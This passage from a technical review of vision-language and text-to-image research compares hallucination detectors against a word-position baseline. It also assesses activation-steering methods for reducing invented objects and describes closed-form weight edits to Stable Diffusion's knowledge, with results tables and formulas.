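| Output entropy | 73.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 68.5 | 65.8 | 67.3 | 71.9 |
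| Internal confidence | 74.8 | 78.6 | 88.1 | 69.1 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 76.2 |
| Contextual Lens | 82.3 | 79.3 | 86.7 | 67.4 | 69.6 | 53.9 | 73.2 |
| GLSim | 82.8 | 83.5 | 86.3 | 64.7 | 79.2 | 80.2 | 79.5 |
| SVAR | 81.4 | 81.1 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 81.0 | 76.2 | 81.3 |
| PAS | 83.4 | 84.0 | 89.1 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| Word position | 83.2 | 83.4 | 88.5 | 73.9 | 77.0 | 72.2 | 79.7 |
| Position ÷ caption length | 84.6 | 84.7 | 88.7 | 74.2 | 77.8 | 72.7 | 80.5 |

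On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position in the caption alone scored 83.2%, almost the same as the best internal detector, PAS, at 83.4%. Dividing position by caption length raised the score to 84.6%, higher than any internal detector. A study that tested only the LLaVA models and compared internal detectors only with output probabilities would have found a clear advantage for several detectors, even though counting words works as well as they do.

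The internal detectors did better against this baseline on newer models. On Gemma-4-E4B, GLSim beat position by 8 points of AUROC, and its AUPRC was 40.5%, compared with 27.2% for position. SVAR had a similar lead on Qwen3VL-8B. Position was also weaker on Objects365, another set of photographs, where its average AUROC was 66.0% and GLSim's was 71.4%. But no internal detector was best everywhere. GLSim came last on Qwen3VL-8B, and Contextual Lens was barely better than guessing on Gemma-4-E4B.

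### Removing the earlier sentences

Two detectors can give similar scores for different reasons. Attention to the image might fall late in a caption because the model has stopped using the image, in which case SVAR would be measuring something useful. Chen and colleagues tested whether the detectors depend on position itself by changing the captions while keeping the objects the same.

The researchers tested objects mentioned in the fifth sentence or later. In one test they deleted every sentence before the object's own, which moves the object to the beginning but also removes the content of those sentences. In the other they replaced each earlier sentence with a vague one of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." This removes most of the content but keeps the object's position nearly the same. They attributed the difference between the two changes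 to position. If deletion lowered a score by 1.0 and replacement by 0.33, position would account for 67% of the drop from deletion.

On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position in the caption accounted for about 20% of the fall in score for Contextual Lens, 67% for GLSim, 93% for SVAR and 98% for PAS. Moving an object earlier in the caption therefore made the two attention detectors score it as more likely to be real, even though the photo and object were the same. Internal confidence didn't change, because the image patches come before the caption and its words can't affect them.

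The direct effect of position was smaller on Qwen3VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4, though SVAR and PAS still showed it. This fits the larger advantage that some internal detectors had over position on those models.

### Blank images and reordered captions

A detector that depends on the image should fail without it. Chen and colleagues kept each caption and its labels but replaced the photo with a plain grey image, then recomputed the scores. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, accuracy fell to chance or below for internal confidence and the two output-based detectors, and to just above chance for Contextual Lens and GLSim. SVAR and PAS hardly changed, so most of their accuracy on this model came from something other than the image. SVAR can stay accurate because a grey image fills as many positions as a photo, and the model can give those positions just as much attention.

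The result depends on the model as well as the detector. Without the image, SVAR lost accuracy on Qwen3VL-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and PAS lost accuracy on InternVL2-8B. SVAR depended less on the image in Qwen3.5-9B than in the older Qwen3VL-8B, so a newer model isn't necessarily better in this respect.

The grey image also helped to separate two sources of hallucination. If the model would still write "boat" after the same words when the grey image replaces the photo, the error probably comes from its knowledge of language. On these errors, every internal detector beat the output-based ones by 0.12 to 0.24 AUPRC on LLaVA-1.5-13B. The internal detectors had no consistent advantage on hallucinations that disappeared when the grey image replaced the photo, which are more likely to come from misreading the photo. If the image encoder represents a log as a boat, the patches may match "boat", and comparing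 the word with the patches won't reveal the mistake.

Dependence on position becomes a practical problem when the user wants a different kind of caption, for example if a blind user asks for small objects that are easy to overlook. Chen and colleagues told the models to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, and compared objects that appeared in both the new and the original captions. Hallucinations came earlier in the new captions. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR and PAS fell nearly to chance, behind internal confidence, Contextual Lens and GLSim. SVAR and PAS also lost accuracy on Qwen3VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4, but by a smaller amount.

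Position is still a sensible detector for checking only ordinary captions, since it requires no extra computation. Internal confidence is the safest of the internal signals if the format may change, because it depends on the image and later text can't alter it. But it is not especially accurate. Its AUROC was 74.8% on LLaVA-1.5-13B, more than 8 points below that of position, and only 62.8% on InternVL3.5-8B.

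### Combining the detectors

Detectors that make different mistakes can help each other. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each detector's score, on captions of 5,000 other COCO photographs. They started with position and added the detectors in groups. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B:

| Scores used | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Position | 0.51 |
| + SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
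| + Contextual Lens and GLSim | 0.61 |
| + internal confidence | 0.66 |
| + output probability and entropy | 0.71 |

The full combination also raised AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89. SVAR and PAS added almost nothing to position, as the sentence tests suggested, while the weaker but more image-dependent signals added a good deal. This is the study's best evidence that a model's internals contain useful information about hallucinations beyond position. On Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B, though, internal confidence and the output-based scores added little once the other detectors were included.

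The combination needs labelled captions for training. Most of the single detectors don't, although several need labels to choose their layers. The combination's weights may also work well only on ordinary captions. Position is one of its inputs, so asking for small objects first could reduce its accuracy too. Chen and colleagues left out detectors that use a second model or several sampled answers, so their results don't show whether internal signals are competitive with those methods, which need more computation.

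### Predicting errors before the answer

All these detectors need a caption to check. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict, before a VLM starts writing, whether it will answer a question wrongly. If the risk is high, the system could decline to answer or pass the question to a stronger model. The probe itself takes 10 to 15 milliseconds, less than 1% of the time a typical answer takes.

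HALP collects 10,000 questions about images from six benchmarks, runs eight VLMs on them, and uses GPT-4 to compare each answer with the correct one. GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of three human annotators on 97% of a sample of 200. The questions cover mathematics, identities and text in images as well as objects, and about two-thirds have yes-or-no answers. HALP therefore predicts wrong answers in general, a much broader target than the invented objects that CHAIR counts.

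For each VLM, the researchers trained separate probes on activations from three places:

1. The image encoder, averaged over all patches, before the language model receives anything.
2. The last image position inside the language model.
3. The last position of the question, where the model has access to both the image and the full question.

Each probe is a small network with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. The researchers trained it on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. For the two positions inside the language model, they tried five layers. The AUROC scores, in per cent, were:

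| Model | Image encoder | Last image position, final layer | End of question, first layer | End of question, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 67.4 | 59.6 | 71.7 | 93.5 (final) |
| Molmo-7B | 68.3 | 68.7 | 76.8 | 93.7 (halfway) |
| Phi-4-VL-5.6B | 61.7 | 77.4 | 86.3 | 93.1 (three-quarters) |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 72.4 | 68.9 | 50.4 | 92.7 (three-quarters) |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 77.0 | 73.8 | 86.2 | 92.6 (halfway) |
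| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.7 | 66.8 | 86.1 | 92.2 (three-quarters) |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 61.1 | 62.7 | 50.0 | 90.5 (three-quarters) |
| FastVLM-7B | 68.3 | 70.3 | 67.2 | 67.2 (first) |

In seven of the eight models, the best probe used the end of the question, usually at a layer in the second half of the network. The exception was FastVLM-7B, whose best probe used the last image position halfway through the network and reached only 70.9%. Anyone using HALP on a new model would therefore have to search for the best position and layer again, with labelled answers from that model.

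An AUROC above 90% still leaves many false alarms, because most answers are right. At the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, the final-layer probe for Molmo-7B caught 80% of the wrong answers, but 46% of the answers it flagged were correct. The probe for Gemma-3-12B caught 71%, and 43% of the answers it flagged were correct. The researchers chose these thresholds on the test questions, so performance on new questions could be somewhat worse.

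HALP has not been tested against a baseline as demanding as word position. Kogilathota and colleagues compare their probes with one another, but report no classifier that uses only the text of the question. Such a classifier might do well, because some kinds of question are much harder than others. The VLMs wrongly answered 46.9% of the questions about video and the order of events, but only 7.1% of those about attributes. A probe could score well by recognising the type of question, without detecting anything about how the model understood the image.

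Two of HALP's own results suggest that this may be happening. First, in Phi-4-VL, Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL, the probe at the end of the question already scored about 86% in the first layer, where the model has had little opportunity to relate the question to the picture. This isn't conclusive, because one layer of attention can gather some information from the image. Second, final-layer probes at the end of the question averaged 87.3% over the eight models when all questions were combined, but scored lower within each of the eight question types. They averaged 69.4% on questions about identities and general knowledge, and 45.6%, slightly worse than guessing, on questions about video and the order of events.

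The probes at the image encoder have no access to the question, and they reached 78.7% on Qwen2.5-VL, so the image contains some information about risk. But each benchmark has its own style of picture, and a probe could learn which styles go with difficult questions. A stricter test would compare the probes with two baselines: a text classifier trained on the same questions without the images, and the model's confidence in its first word. The comparison would use a benchmark left out of all training.

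## Reducing hallucinations by changing internal activations

Changing a model's activations to reduce its mistakes is a stronger test of an internal finding than using the finding to detect them. A detector can predict mistakes from a signal that has no influence on them. Word position, for example, can predict false objects, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to change inside the model. If a signal has no influence on the output, changing it would leave the caption as it was.

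Even if changing a model's activations reduces hallucinations, that doesn't prove the explanation behind the change. The hallucination rate can fall for other reasons, the simplest being that the model mentions fewer things.

### Fewer objects, fewer mistakes

Suppose a caption names ten objects that are in the photo and four that aren't. Here are three ways to change it:

| Caption | True objects | False objects | False share (CHAIR_I) |
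|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 4 | 29% |
| Half of each kind dropped | 5 | 2 | 29% |
| Last sentences cut off | 8 | 1 | 11% |
| Three false objects removed | 10 | 1 | 9% |

Dropping half the objects from captions at random leaves CHAIR_I unchanged but lowers CHAIR_S, because some captions lose all their false objects. Cutting off the last sentences lowers both scores, since false objects tend to come late. This scores almost as well on CHAIR as removing only the false objects, although the model is no better at recognizing what is in the photo. But it lowers recall, the share of the objects in the photo that the caption mentions, because it also removes real objects.

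In *Hallucination-Aware Intermediate Representation Edit in Large Vision-Language Models*, Suo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that 51.3% of captions from an unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned an object that wasn't in the image when the limit was 512 tokens, but only 20.4% did when the limit was 64. None of the methods below gets the rate for LLaVA-1.5's full-length captions down to 20.4%, so a lower rate means little unless recall and caption length are also reported.

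### Subtracting an object's direction

Jiang and colleagues turned their logit-lens detector into an editing method, ProjectAway. To remove a boat from the caption of the duck photo, it works as follows:

1. Run the word "boat" through the language model and take its activation *t* at a chosen layer.
2. At a chosen layer, take the activation *k* of each image patch and compute the dot product *k·t*.
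3. If this is positive, subtract a multiple of *t*:

$$k \leftarrow k - \alpha\,\frac{k \cdot t}{\lVert t \rVert^2}\,t.$$

4. Let the model write the caption from the edited activations.

With α = 1, this removes the part of *k* that lies along "boat". The best value for LLaVA-1.5-7B was 3.5, which reverses that part and makes it 2.5 times as large, so the method pushes patches away from "boat" instead of only erasing it.

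The researchers first used COCO's annotations to tell the method which objects were false. Editing objects one at a time removed 86% of the false ones from LLaVA's captions but only 7% of the true ones, which is good evidence that false objects have weaker support in the image activations. Editing all of a photo's false objects at once reduced the total across 5,000 photos from 4,372 to 3,348 and left the number of true objects almost unchanged (15,053 before and 15,061 after). These edits removed 73% of the targeted objects, but the total number of false objects fell by only 23%, so the new captions must contain many false objects that the old ones didn't.

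Without annotations, the method edits out every object whose internal confidence is below 0.1. On 500 photos, this lowered CHAIR_S from 52.4% to 42.0%. CHAIR_S also fell on two stronger models, from 23.8% to 17.2% on LLaVA-NeXT and from 9.2% to 6.6% on Cambrian-1, with no change in recall. The captions became nonsensical when α was too large.

### Adding a fixed direction

ProjectAway needs a new direction for each object. *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduces VTI, which computes its directions once, from 50 examples, and adds the same ones for every photo and question. VTI has a visual and a textual part.

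The visual part came from the observation that averaging the image encoder's activations over many noisy copies of a photo reduces hallucinations, although adding noise to a photo tends to increase them. Averaging for every new photo would be slow, so the researchers compute a direction in advance from example images. They mask random patches of each image, average the activations over 50 such copies, and subtract the activations of the original. They then take the main direction of these differences across the examples (their first principal component) and add it throughout the image encoder. For the textual part, they pair correct captions with versions into which a GPT model has inserted false details, find the main direction of the differences in the same way, and add it in the language model.

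On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_S fell from 51.0% to 35.8%, and recall rose from 75.2% to 76.8%. The average caption shrank from 102 to 94 tokens. Liu and colleagues had chosen the intervention strengths for this test to keep caption length similar.

In a later, less favourable test, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* that VTI lowered CHAIR_S from 48.8% to 40.7%, but also lowered recall from 77.7% to 75.1% and shortened captions from 99 to 80 tokens. They then gave the model the same text with and without VTI and compared the score of the end-of-caption token with that of the best alternative at each step. VTI narrowed the gap throughout, making the model more likely to stop. They conclude that VTI works by ending captions early. That probably explains part of the effect, but a fair test would compare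 VTI's captions with the original captions cut to 80 tokens.

The same paper proposes MESA, which aims to find a direction that affects only hallucinations. MESA trains a small network to alter the image activations so that the model's most likely next words resemble those it predicts for a damaged photo, while less likely words keep their usual probabilities. The difference between the original and altered activations gives the steering direction. On LLaVA-1.5, MESA lowered CHAIR_S to 31.0%, with a recall of 75.8% and an average length of 94 tokens. On Qwen-VL, CHAIR_S fell from 38.7% to 29.0% with no loss of recall and slightly longer captions, so a fixed direction can reduce false objects without shortening the text.

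### Turning down attention heads

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VIB-Probe*, start from a trained detector. Their probe takes the outputs of all attention heads in the language model and compresses them to 256 numbers. A penalty during training discourages it from keeping information that doesn't help predict hallucinations. It then gives each token a risk score *s*. When *s* passes a threshold, the method intervenes before the model chooses the token:

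1. Compute the gradient *g* of *s* with respect to each head's output *o*.
2. Select the 5% of heads for which the size of ⟨g, o⟩ is largest.
3. Multiply each selected head's output by

$$1 - \lambda \max(0, \langle g, o \rangle).$$

4. Run the step again and choose a token from the new probabilities.

On 500 COCO photos, CHAIR_S fell from 59.3% to 44.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 40.7% to 32.1% for LLaVA-1.6-7B. PAI, a simpler method that increases attention to the image and subtracts the model's text-only predictions, lowered the scores to 46.7% and 35.3%.

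The gradient shows which heads affect the probe's score, but these may not be the heads that cause the mistake. A comparison with random heads would help test this, but the paper doesn't report one. It also doesn't report recall or caption length. The changes may also be tiny, because with λ = 0.001, a head loses half its output only if ⟨g, o⟩ reaches 500.

### Amplifying features of the image

Contrastive Neuron Steering (CNS) changes the image encoder's output before the language model receives it. *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering* (Lyu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on that output. Ten features were among the 20 most active for every image and seemed to represent general textures and colours. Others responded to specific content such as cats or grass.

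Setting these specific features to zero reduced LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects from 84.6% to 63.1%. Removing random features barely changed accuracy, but the random ones came from outside the 20 most active, so removing them took away less information. The test shows that the model needs the specific features to recognise objects, but it doesn't establish Lyu and colleagues' conclusion that disrupting them is the main cause of hallucinations.

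CNS encodes both the photo *v* and a noisy copy *v′*, and exaggerates the difference between their features:

$$\tilde{z} = z(v) + \lambda\,[z(v) - z(v')].$$

With λ = 1, a feature that is 3 on the photo and 1 on the noisy copy rises to 5. A feature that noise strengthens falls, and the ten constant features don't change.

CHAIR_S fell from 55.1% to 51.2% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 30.2% to 29.2% on LLaVA-NeXT. These gains are small, but they don't seem to come from mentioning fewer objects. On AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, the captions covered 52.4% of the annotated objects, up from 51.0%. Scores on four general benchmarks also rose slightly.

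It's unclear how much the SAE contributes. Its decoder is linear, so apart from the ten constant features, the edit just exaggerates the difference between the SAE's reconstructions of the two images. Anyone could exaggerate the difference between the original vectors without an SAE. Leaving the constant features alone does require the SAE, and that accounts for 1.2 of the 3.9 points gained on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

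### Editing only the risky words

HIRE, a method by Suo and colleagues, trains two small networks, an editor and a router. The editor learns from pairs of activations for the same text, one with a clear photo and one with a noisy photo. It separates a token's meaning from signs of hallucination, then computes a change that reduces those signs. The router uses each token's activation after the first layer to determine whether the editor should change that token's activations in later layers.

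On LLaVA-1.5-7B, selective editing reduced CHAIR_S from 51.3% to 30.2%. Editing every token gave 30.4%, so using the router to edit only when it detected a risk of hallucination made little difference to the hallucination rate. The router did save computation, which was 15% above the unmodified model's with it and 59% above without it. Reversing the edit increased hallucinations in proportion to the strength of the reversed edit, which supports the claim that the direction influences them.

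HIRE also reduced hallucinations when all captions had the same 64-token limit, so shorter text is a less likely explanation for the improvement. CHAIR_S fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 25.4% to 14.8% on InstructBLIP. The effect on how many real objects the captions mentioned varied. AMBER coverage rose from 44.5% to 49.9% on LLaVA-1.5-7B but fell from 51.2% to 49.0% on the 13B version. The rise is uncertain because Lyu and colleagues measured 51.0% for an unmodified LLaVA-1.5. General ability hardly changed, with MME staying at 1,752 and SEED-Bench falling from 64.3 to 63.8.

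The table compares the methods on LLaVA-1.5. A dash means that the main results give no figure for this model.

| Method | CHAIR_S, % | CHAIR_I, % | True objects mentioned, % | Caption length, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProjectAway | 52.4 → 42.0 | 15.0 → 12.2 | – | – |
| VTI | 51.0 → 35.8 | 15.2 → 11.1 | 75.2 → 76.8 | 102 → 94 |
| VTI, retested | 48.8 → 40.7 | 13.4 → 12.0 | 77.7 → 75.1 | 99 → 80 |
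| MESA | 48.8 → 31.0 | 13.4 → 8.6 | 77.7 → 75.8 | 99 → 94 |
| VIB-Probe | 59.3 → 44.9 | 18.2 → 14.1 | – | – |
| CNS | 55.1 → 51.2 | 16.4 → 14.8 | 51.0 → 52.4 (AMBER) | – |
| HIRE | 51.3 → 30.2 | 16.8 → 9.7 | 44.5 → 49.9 (AMBER) | – |

MESA has the best evidence of a large reduction in hallucinations with little loss of true objects, though its creators ran the test themselves. HIRE reduces hallucinations about as much, but its router was trained on COCO captions ranked by CHAIR_I, which is close to training on the test. A version trained on another dataset, Visual Genome, did almost as well, with a CHAIR_S of 30.6%.

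### Saying "yes" more often

Most of these papers also use POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a boat in the image?" Half the correct answers are "yes". A tendency towards one answer can affect the result, although caption length can't. If a model answers "no" too often, a change that makes it answer "yes" more often can raise its accuracy even if it doesn't recognise objects any better.

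The reported scores are enough to check this. If *A* is accuracy and *F* is the F1 score, the share of real objects that get a "yes" is

$$r = \frac{F(1-A)}{1-F},$$

and the share of absent objects that get one is r + 1 − 2A. For LLaVA-1.5, this gives approximately the following percentages. "Popular" means that the absent objects are ones that are common in the dataset.

| Method and questions | Accuracy | All "yes" answers | "Yes" to real objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
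|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRE, popular | 82.6 → 87.7 | 41 → 51 | 74 → 89 | 8 → 14 |
| VIB-Probe, all | 82.6 → 83.7 | 54 → 60 | 87 → 94 | 22 → 26 |
| VTI, all | 79.8 → 86.5 | 48 → 46 | 78 → 82 | 18 → 9 |
| CNS, popular | 81.3 → 84.7 | 56 → 56 | 87 → 91 | 24 → 21 |

HIRE and VIB-Probe raised accuracy, but the model also answered "yes" for more absent objects, which counts as hallucination on this test. VTI and CNS improved results on questions about both present and absent objects, with little change in the share of "yes" answers.

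HIRE probably makes the model better at distinguishing real from absent objects, not just more inclined to answer "yes". If the model's evidence for real and absent objects follows two normal curves of equal width, the best possible threshold for answering "yes" would have raised the unmodified model's accuracy to about 84%, still below HIRE's 87.7%. This estimate depends on the assumed curves.

Another reason for caution is that the baselines differ between papers. On the same popular questions, the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" 41% of the time in one paper and 56% in another. This 15-point gap is larger than the change produced by any of the four methods, and differences in prompts or decoding settings may explain it.

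### Methods that don't read the internals

Contrastive decoding runs the model twice for each token, once with the photo and once with a distorted input that makes hallucinations more likely. It then lowers the scores of tokens that the second run favours, since these probably come from learned language patterns rather than the photo.

The results for VCD, the best-known version, are inconsistent. On LLaVA-1.5, Suo and colleagues report that it lowered CHAIR_S from 51.3% to 46.8%, while Lyu and colleagues report a drop from 55.1% to 53.4%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that VCD scored 56.3%, worse than the 48.8% for greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word. VCD chose its words partly at random in that test, but the unmodified model scored at most 52.8% when it did the same. On Qwen-VL, VCD lowered CHAIR_S by only one point, while recall fell from 72.7% to 64.9%. VCD is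 also slow, taking 6.4 seconds per caption in Lyu and colleagues' measurements, compared with 3.2 for the unmodified model and 3.6 for CNS.

Internal edits therefore compare well with contrastive decoding, but some methods that train the model further score better. HACL, which retrains the model with hallucinated captions as negative examples, reached 87.7% on POPE, compared with 87.3% for HIRE. With a 64-token limit, a method that combines contrastive decoding with preference training had a CHAIR_S of 13.5%, compared with HIRE's 15.2%. HIRE also trains 50 million new parameters on thousands of COCO examples, so its main advantages over fine-tuning are that it takes less compute to train and that users can switch it off.

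The main comparisons leave out prompting. Without access to activations, a user could ask for a short caption or tell the model to mention only objects it is sure about. Prompting beat steering in AxBench's tests on language models. Since a 64-token limit already reduces hallucinations substantially, prompting could be hard to beat here too, especially for users who don't need every object in the photo mentioned.

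## Editing what an image generator knows

Model editing permanently changes a few of a model's weights to alter one piece of knowledge while leaving the rest of its behaviour intact. The steering methods for hallucinations don't change the weights, so their effect ends when the user switches them off. An image generator's knowledge is mostly about how things look. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, for example, draw red roses when the prompt gives no colour, almost always draw a man for "a CEO", and draw Donald Trump for "the President of the United States".

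### What an edit has to do

Model editing overlaps with several other terms. Fine-tuning can serve the same purpose as an edit, but it is slower and usually changes more weights. Erasure is the goal of making the model stop producing some concept, and an edit is one way to reach it. Image editing changes a single picture and leaves the generator unchanged.

Researchers judge edits to image generators by the same three measures as edits to language models. Suppose someone edits a model so that "a dog" produces a green dog. Efficacy is how often that exact prompt gives a green dog. Generality is how often related prompts, such as "a puppy" or "a bulldog", give green dogs. Specificity is how often prompts the edit shouldn't affect, such as "a cat", still give ordinary results. Generality and specificity tend to conflict, because an edit that changes images of puppies may also change images of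 cats.

### The closed-form edit

Most of the edits below come from a formula and need no training. Let *W* be a weight matrix, *k* an input vector, such as the text encoder's vector for "roses", and *v\** the output that *k* should produce. The new matrix *W′* should send *k* close to *v\** without moving far from *W*, so it minimises

$$\lVert W'k - v^{*}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W' - W\rVert^2,$$

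where λ sets the price of changing the weights. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to *W′* is zero:

$$(W'k - v^{*})k^{\top} + \lambda (W' - W) = 0.$$

Collecting the terms in *W′* gives *W′*(λI + kkᵀ) = λW + v\*kᵀ, and therefore

$$W' = (\lambda W + v^{*}k^{\top})(\lambda I + kk^{\top})^{-1}.$$

The inverse exists whenever λ is positive. To make several edits at once, replace v\*kᵀ and kkᵀ with their sums over all the edits.

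For a single edit, the formula also shows what happens to any other input *q*:

$$W'q = Wq + \frac{k \cdot q}{\lambda + \lVert k\rVert^2}\,(v^{*} - Wk).$$

The edit moves every input in the same direction, by an amount proportional to the input's dot product with *k*. Suppose *W* is the identity matrix, k = (1, 0), v\* = (0, 1) and λ = 0.1. The edited matrix sends *k* to (0.09, 0.91), close to the target. The input (0, 1) has a dot product of zero with *k*, so it does not change. But a related input, (0.8, 0.6), moves to (0.07, 1.33), although the edit did not target it. The spillover that turns puppies green can also turn cats green, because the formula uses only the similarity between vectors and does not account for which similar concepts the user had in mind.

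### Editing the layers that read the prompt

*Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) applied this formula to the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The key and value matrices in these layers take only the text encoder's vectors as input, and these vectors stay the same as the image is denoised, so one edit to the matrices applies at every step.

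The TIME method takes a source prompt, such as "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, such as "a pack of blue roses". It matches the words that appear in both and drops "blue". The vector for "roses" in the destination prompt still carries the colour, because the text encoder has mixed information between the words. TIME then edits the key and value matrices so that "roses" in the source prompt produces the keys and values of "roses" in the destination prompt. It does this in all 16 cross-attention layers, which changes 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters and takes about 0.4 seconds.

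To test the method, Orgad and colleagues wrote 147 edits, each with five related prompts that should change and five neighbouring ones that shouldn't. They kept the 104 edits for which the unedited model could draw the desired result when asked directly. For each prompt they generated 24 images and used CLIP to decide whether each one fitted the source or the destination better. The results, in per cent, were:

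| Measure | Unedited model | After TIME | Unedited model, attribute stated in the prompt where wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 10.5 | 88.1 | 98.1 |
| Generality | 12.3 | 69.0 | 94.7 |
| Specificity | 90.1 | 68.3 | 90.1 |

Specificity fell by 22 points, but the usual measures of image quality hardly reflected the drop. One of these, FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, even improved slightly, from 12.67 to 12.10 (lower is better). An edit can therefore change the objects closest to its target while leaving most pictures looking fine.

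Raising λ protects neighbouring concepts but makes the edit carry over less to related ones. On eight validation edits, generality was 67.8% and specificity 65.4% with λ = 0.1, compared with 33.1% and 74.5% with λ = 100,000. Orgad and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the text encoder towards the same targets. The best setting reached only 57.9% generality and 47.4% specificity, took ten minutes, and often produced incoherent images. This is a fairly weak baseline because its training objective included no examples of prompts to leave unchanged.

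The last column of the table shows a more serious problem with editing the model, which is that simply writing "blue roses" in the prompt works better. Editing is useful when a provider wants to change what the model does for users who don't mention the colour, but the provider could also add the word to their prompts automatically. Orgad and colleagues tested a version of this for gender stereotypes in 35 professions, inserting "male" or "female" into prompts at random. They measured deviation from an equal gender split on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means everyone has the same gender. The unedited model averaged 0.57, TIME 0.28 and the random prompts 0.14.

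They object that random insertion can't adapt to context. After an edit to "physician", "a pregnant doctor" still produced only women, whereas random insertion would sometimes create a prompt for a pregnant male doctor. A language model that rewrites prompts could probably avoid this mistake, so rewriting may be the better choice for a company that controls the prompt. But rewriting gives no protection once people can download the model and prompt it directly.

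### Protecting neighbouring concepts

TIME's penalty on changing the weights treats all inputs alike. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, let the user name concepts to protect. If *E* is the set of edited concepts and *P* the protected set, their method (UCE) minimises

$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W'c_i - v_i^{*}\rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W'c_j - Wc_j\rVert^2,$$

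where each *c* is a text vector. The solution has the same form as before:

$$W' = \Big(\sum_{i \in E} v_i^{*}c_i^{\top} + \sum_{j \in P} Wc_jc_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_ic_i^{\top} + \sum_{j \in P} c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

To make sure that the inverse exists, they also protect every coordinate direction. If *P* contains nothing else, the method reduces to TIME.

In the earlier example, suppose we protect the related input (0.8, 0.6) and keep λ = 0.1. That input now moves only to (0.66, 0.74), and *k* still goes most of the way to its target, to (0.19, 0.81). But (0, 1), which the first edit left alone, moves to (0.84, 0.16). A 2 × 2 matrix can match chosen outputs for only two independent inputs, so protecting one input shifts the unwanted change to another. Real text vectors have hundreds of entries, so an edit can protect more inputs, but the number is still limited.

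Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to even out the gender split in generated images of professions. They set the strength of each edit separately, checked the results after each round, and moved a profession to the protected list once its split was close to equal. With 250 images per profession, the average deviation from an equal split fell from 0.67 to 0.22. TIME reached 0.44, and TIME with their protection term reached 0.31. Protection accounts for a little over half of UCE's improvement over TIME, and the rest presumably comes from tuning the strengths. Individual professions could still get worse. The deviation for counsellors rose from 0.06 to 0.40.

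Both methods edit every cross-attention layer because the architecture feeds text into the image network through these layers, so neither depends on finding where a particular piece of knowledge is stored.

### Tracing knowledge through Stable Diffusion

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted causal tracing to look for knowledge in Stable Diffusion 1.4 before editing it. In a caption such as "A bicycle in the style of Monet", they added noise to the vector for "Monet", then restored one layer's original activations at every denoising step. They checked whether the style came back using the CLIP score, the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the caption.

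They ran this on 168 captions about objects, 560 about style, 560 about colour and 56 about actions. To set the score above which a layer counted as causal, they had people judge the restored images for ten captions per attribute.

Many of the U-Net's 70 layers could restore an attribute, and which ones did so depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colour or actions, while a cross-attention layer in the middle of the network restored only actions. Of the text encoder's 24 layers, only the first self-attention layer restored the image, at the last word of the subject, and it did so for every attribute. The tracing results were the same for the larger CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Earlier tracing in language models had instead pointed to MLPs in the middle layers.

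Basu and colleagues then applied the closed-form edit to that one layer's output matrix. Their method, Diff-QuickFix, takes less than a second. When they updated the US president from Donald Trump to Joe Biden and made similar corrections for other offices, the images' CLIP score with the outdated answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and their score with the correct one rose from 0.22 to 0.29. Scores on nine unedited concepts stayed essentially the same.

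The same edit failed in all 11 of the text encoder's other self-attention layers. This is the best evidence that tracing can show where to edit an image generator. The other edits may have failed because the U-Net receives the vectors of all the words in the prompt. By the second layer, the vectors of later words already contain information from the subject, so an edit to the subject's vector comes too late to change them.

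The comparison left out the encoder's MLPs and the whole U-Net, so it doesn't show that the traced layer is the best place to edit, let alone the only good one. Basu and colleagues were surprised to find that the U-Net's cross-attention layers were mostly not causal, yet TIME edits those layers and succeeds 88% of the time on the edited prompt. A layer can therefore be a good place to edit even if restoring it alone doesn't bring the image back.

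An edit to the text encoder can change what a name produces while leaving the U-Net able to draw what the name referred to. After an edit that replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower. A model edited to forget Van Gogh's style still produced it when given the prompt "Starry Night painting", which doesn't name the painter.

### Swapping the prompt in a few layers

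Not every text encoder has a single causal layer. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found no such layer in SD-XL, which combines two CLIP-type encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses T5. They had little more success tracing the U-Nets, where about 5% of SD-XL's layers were causal and DeepFloyd had no strong causal layer.

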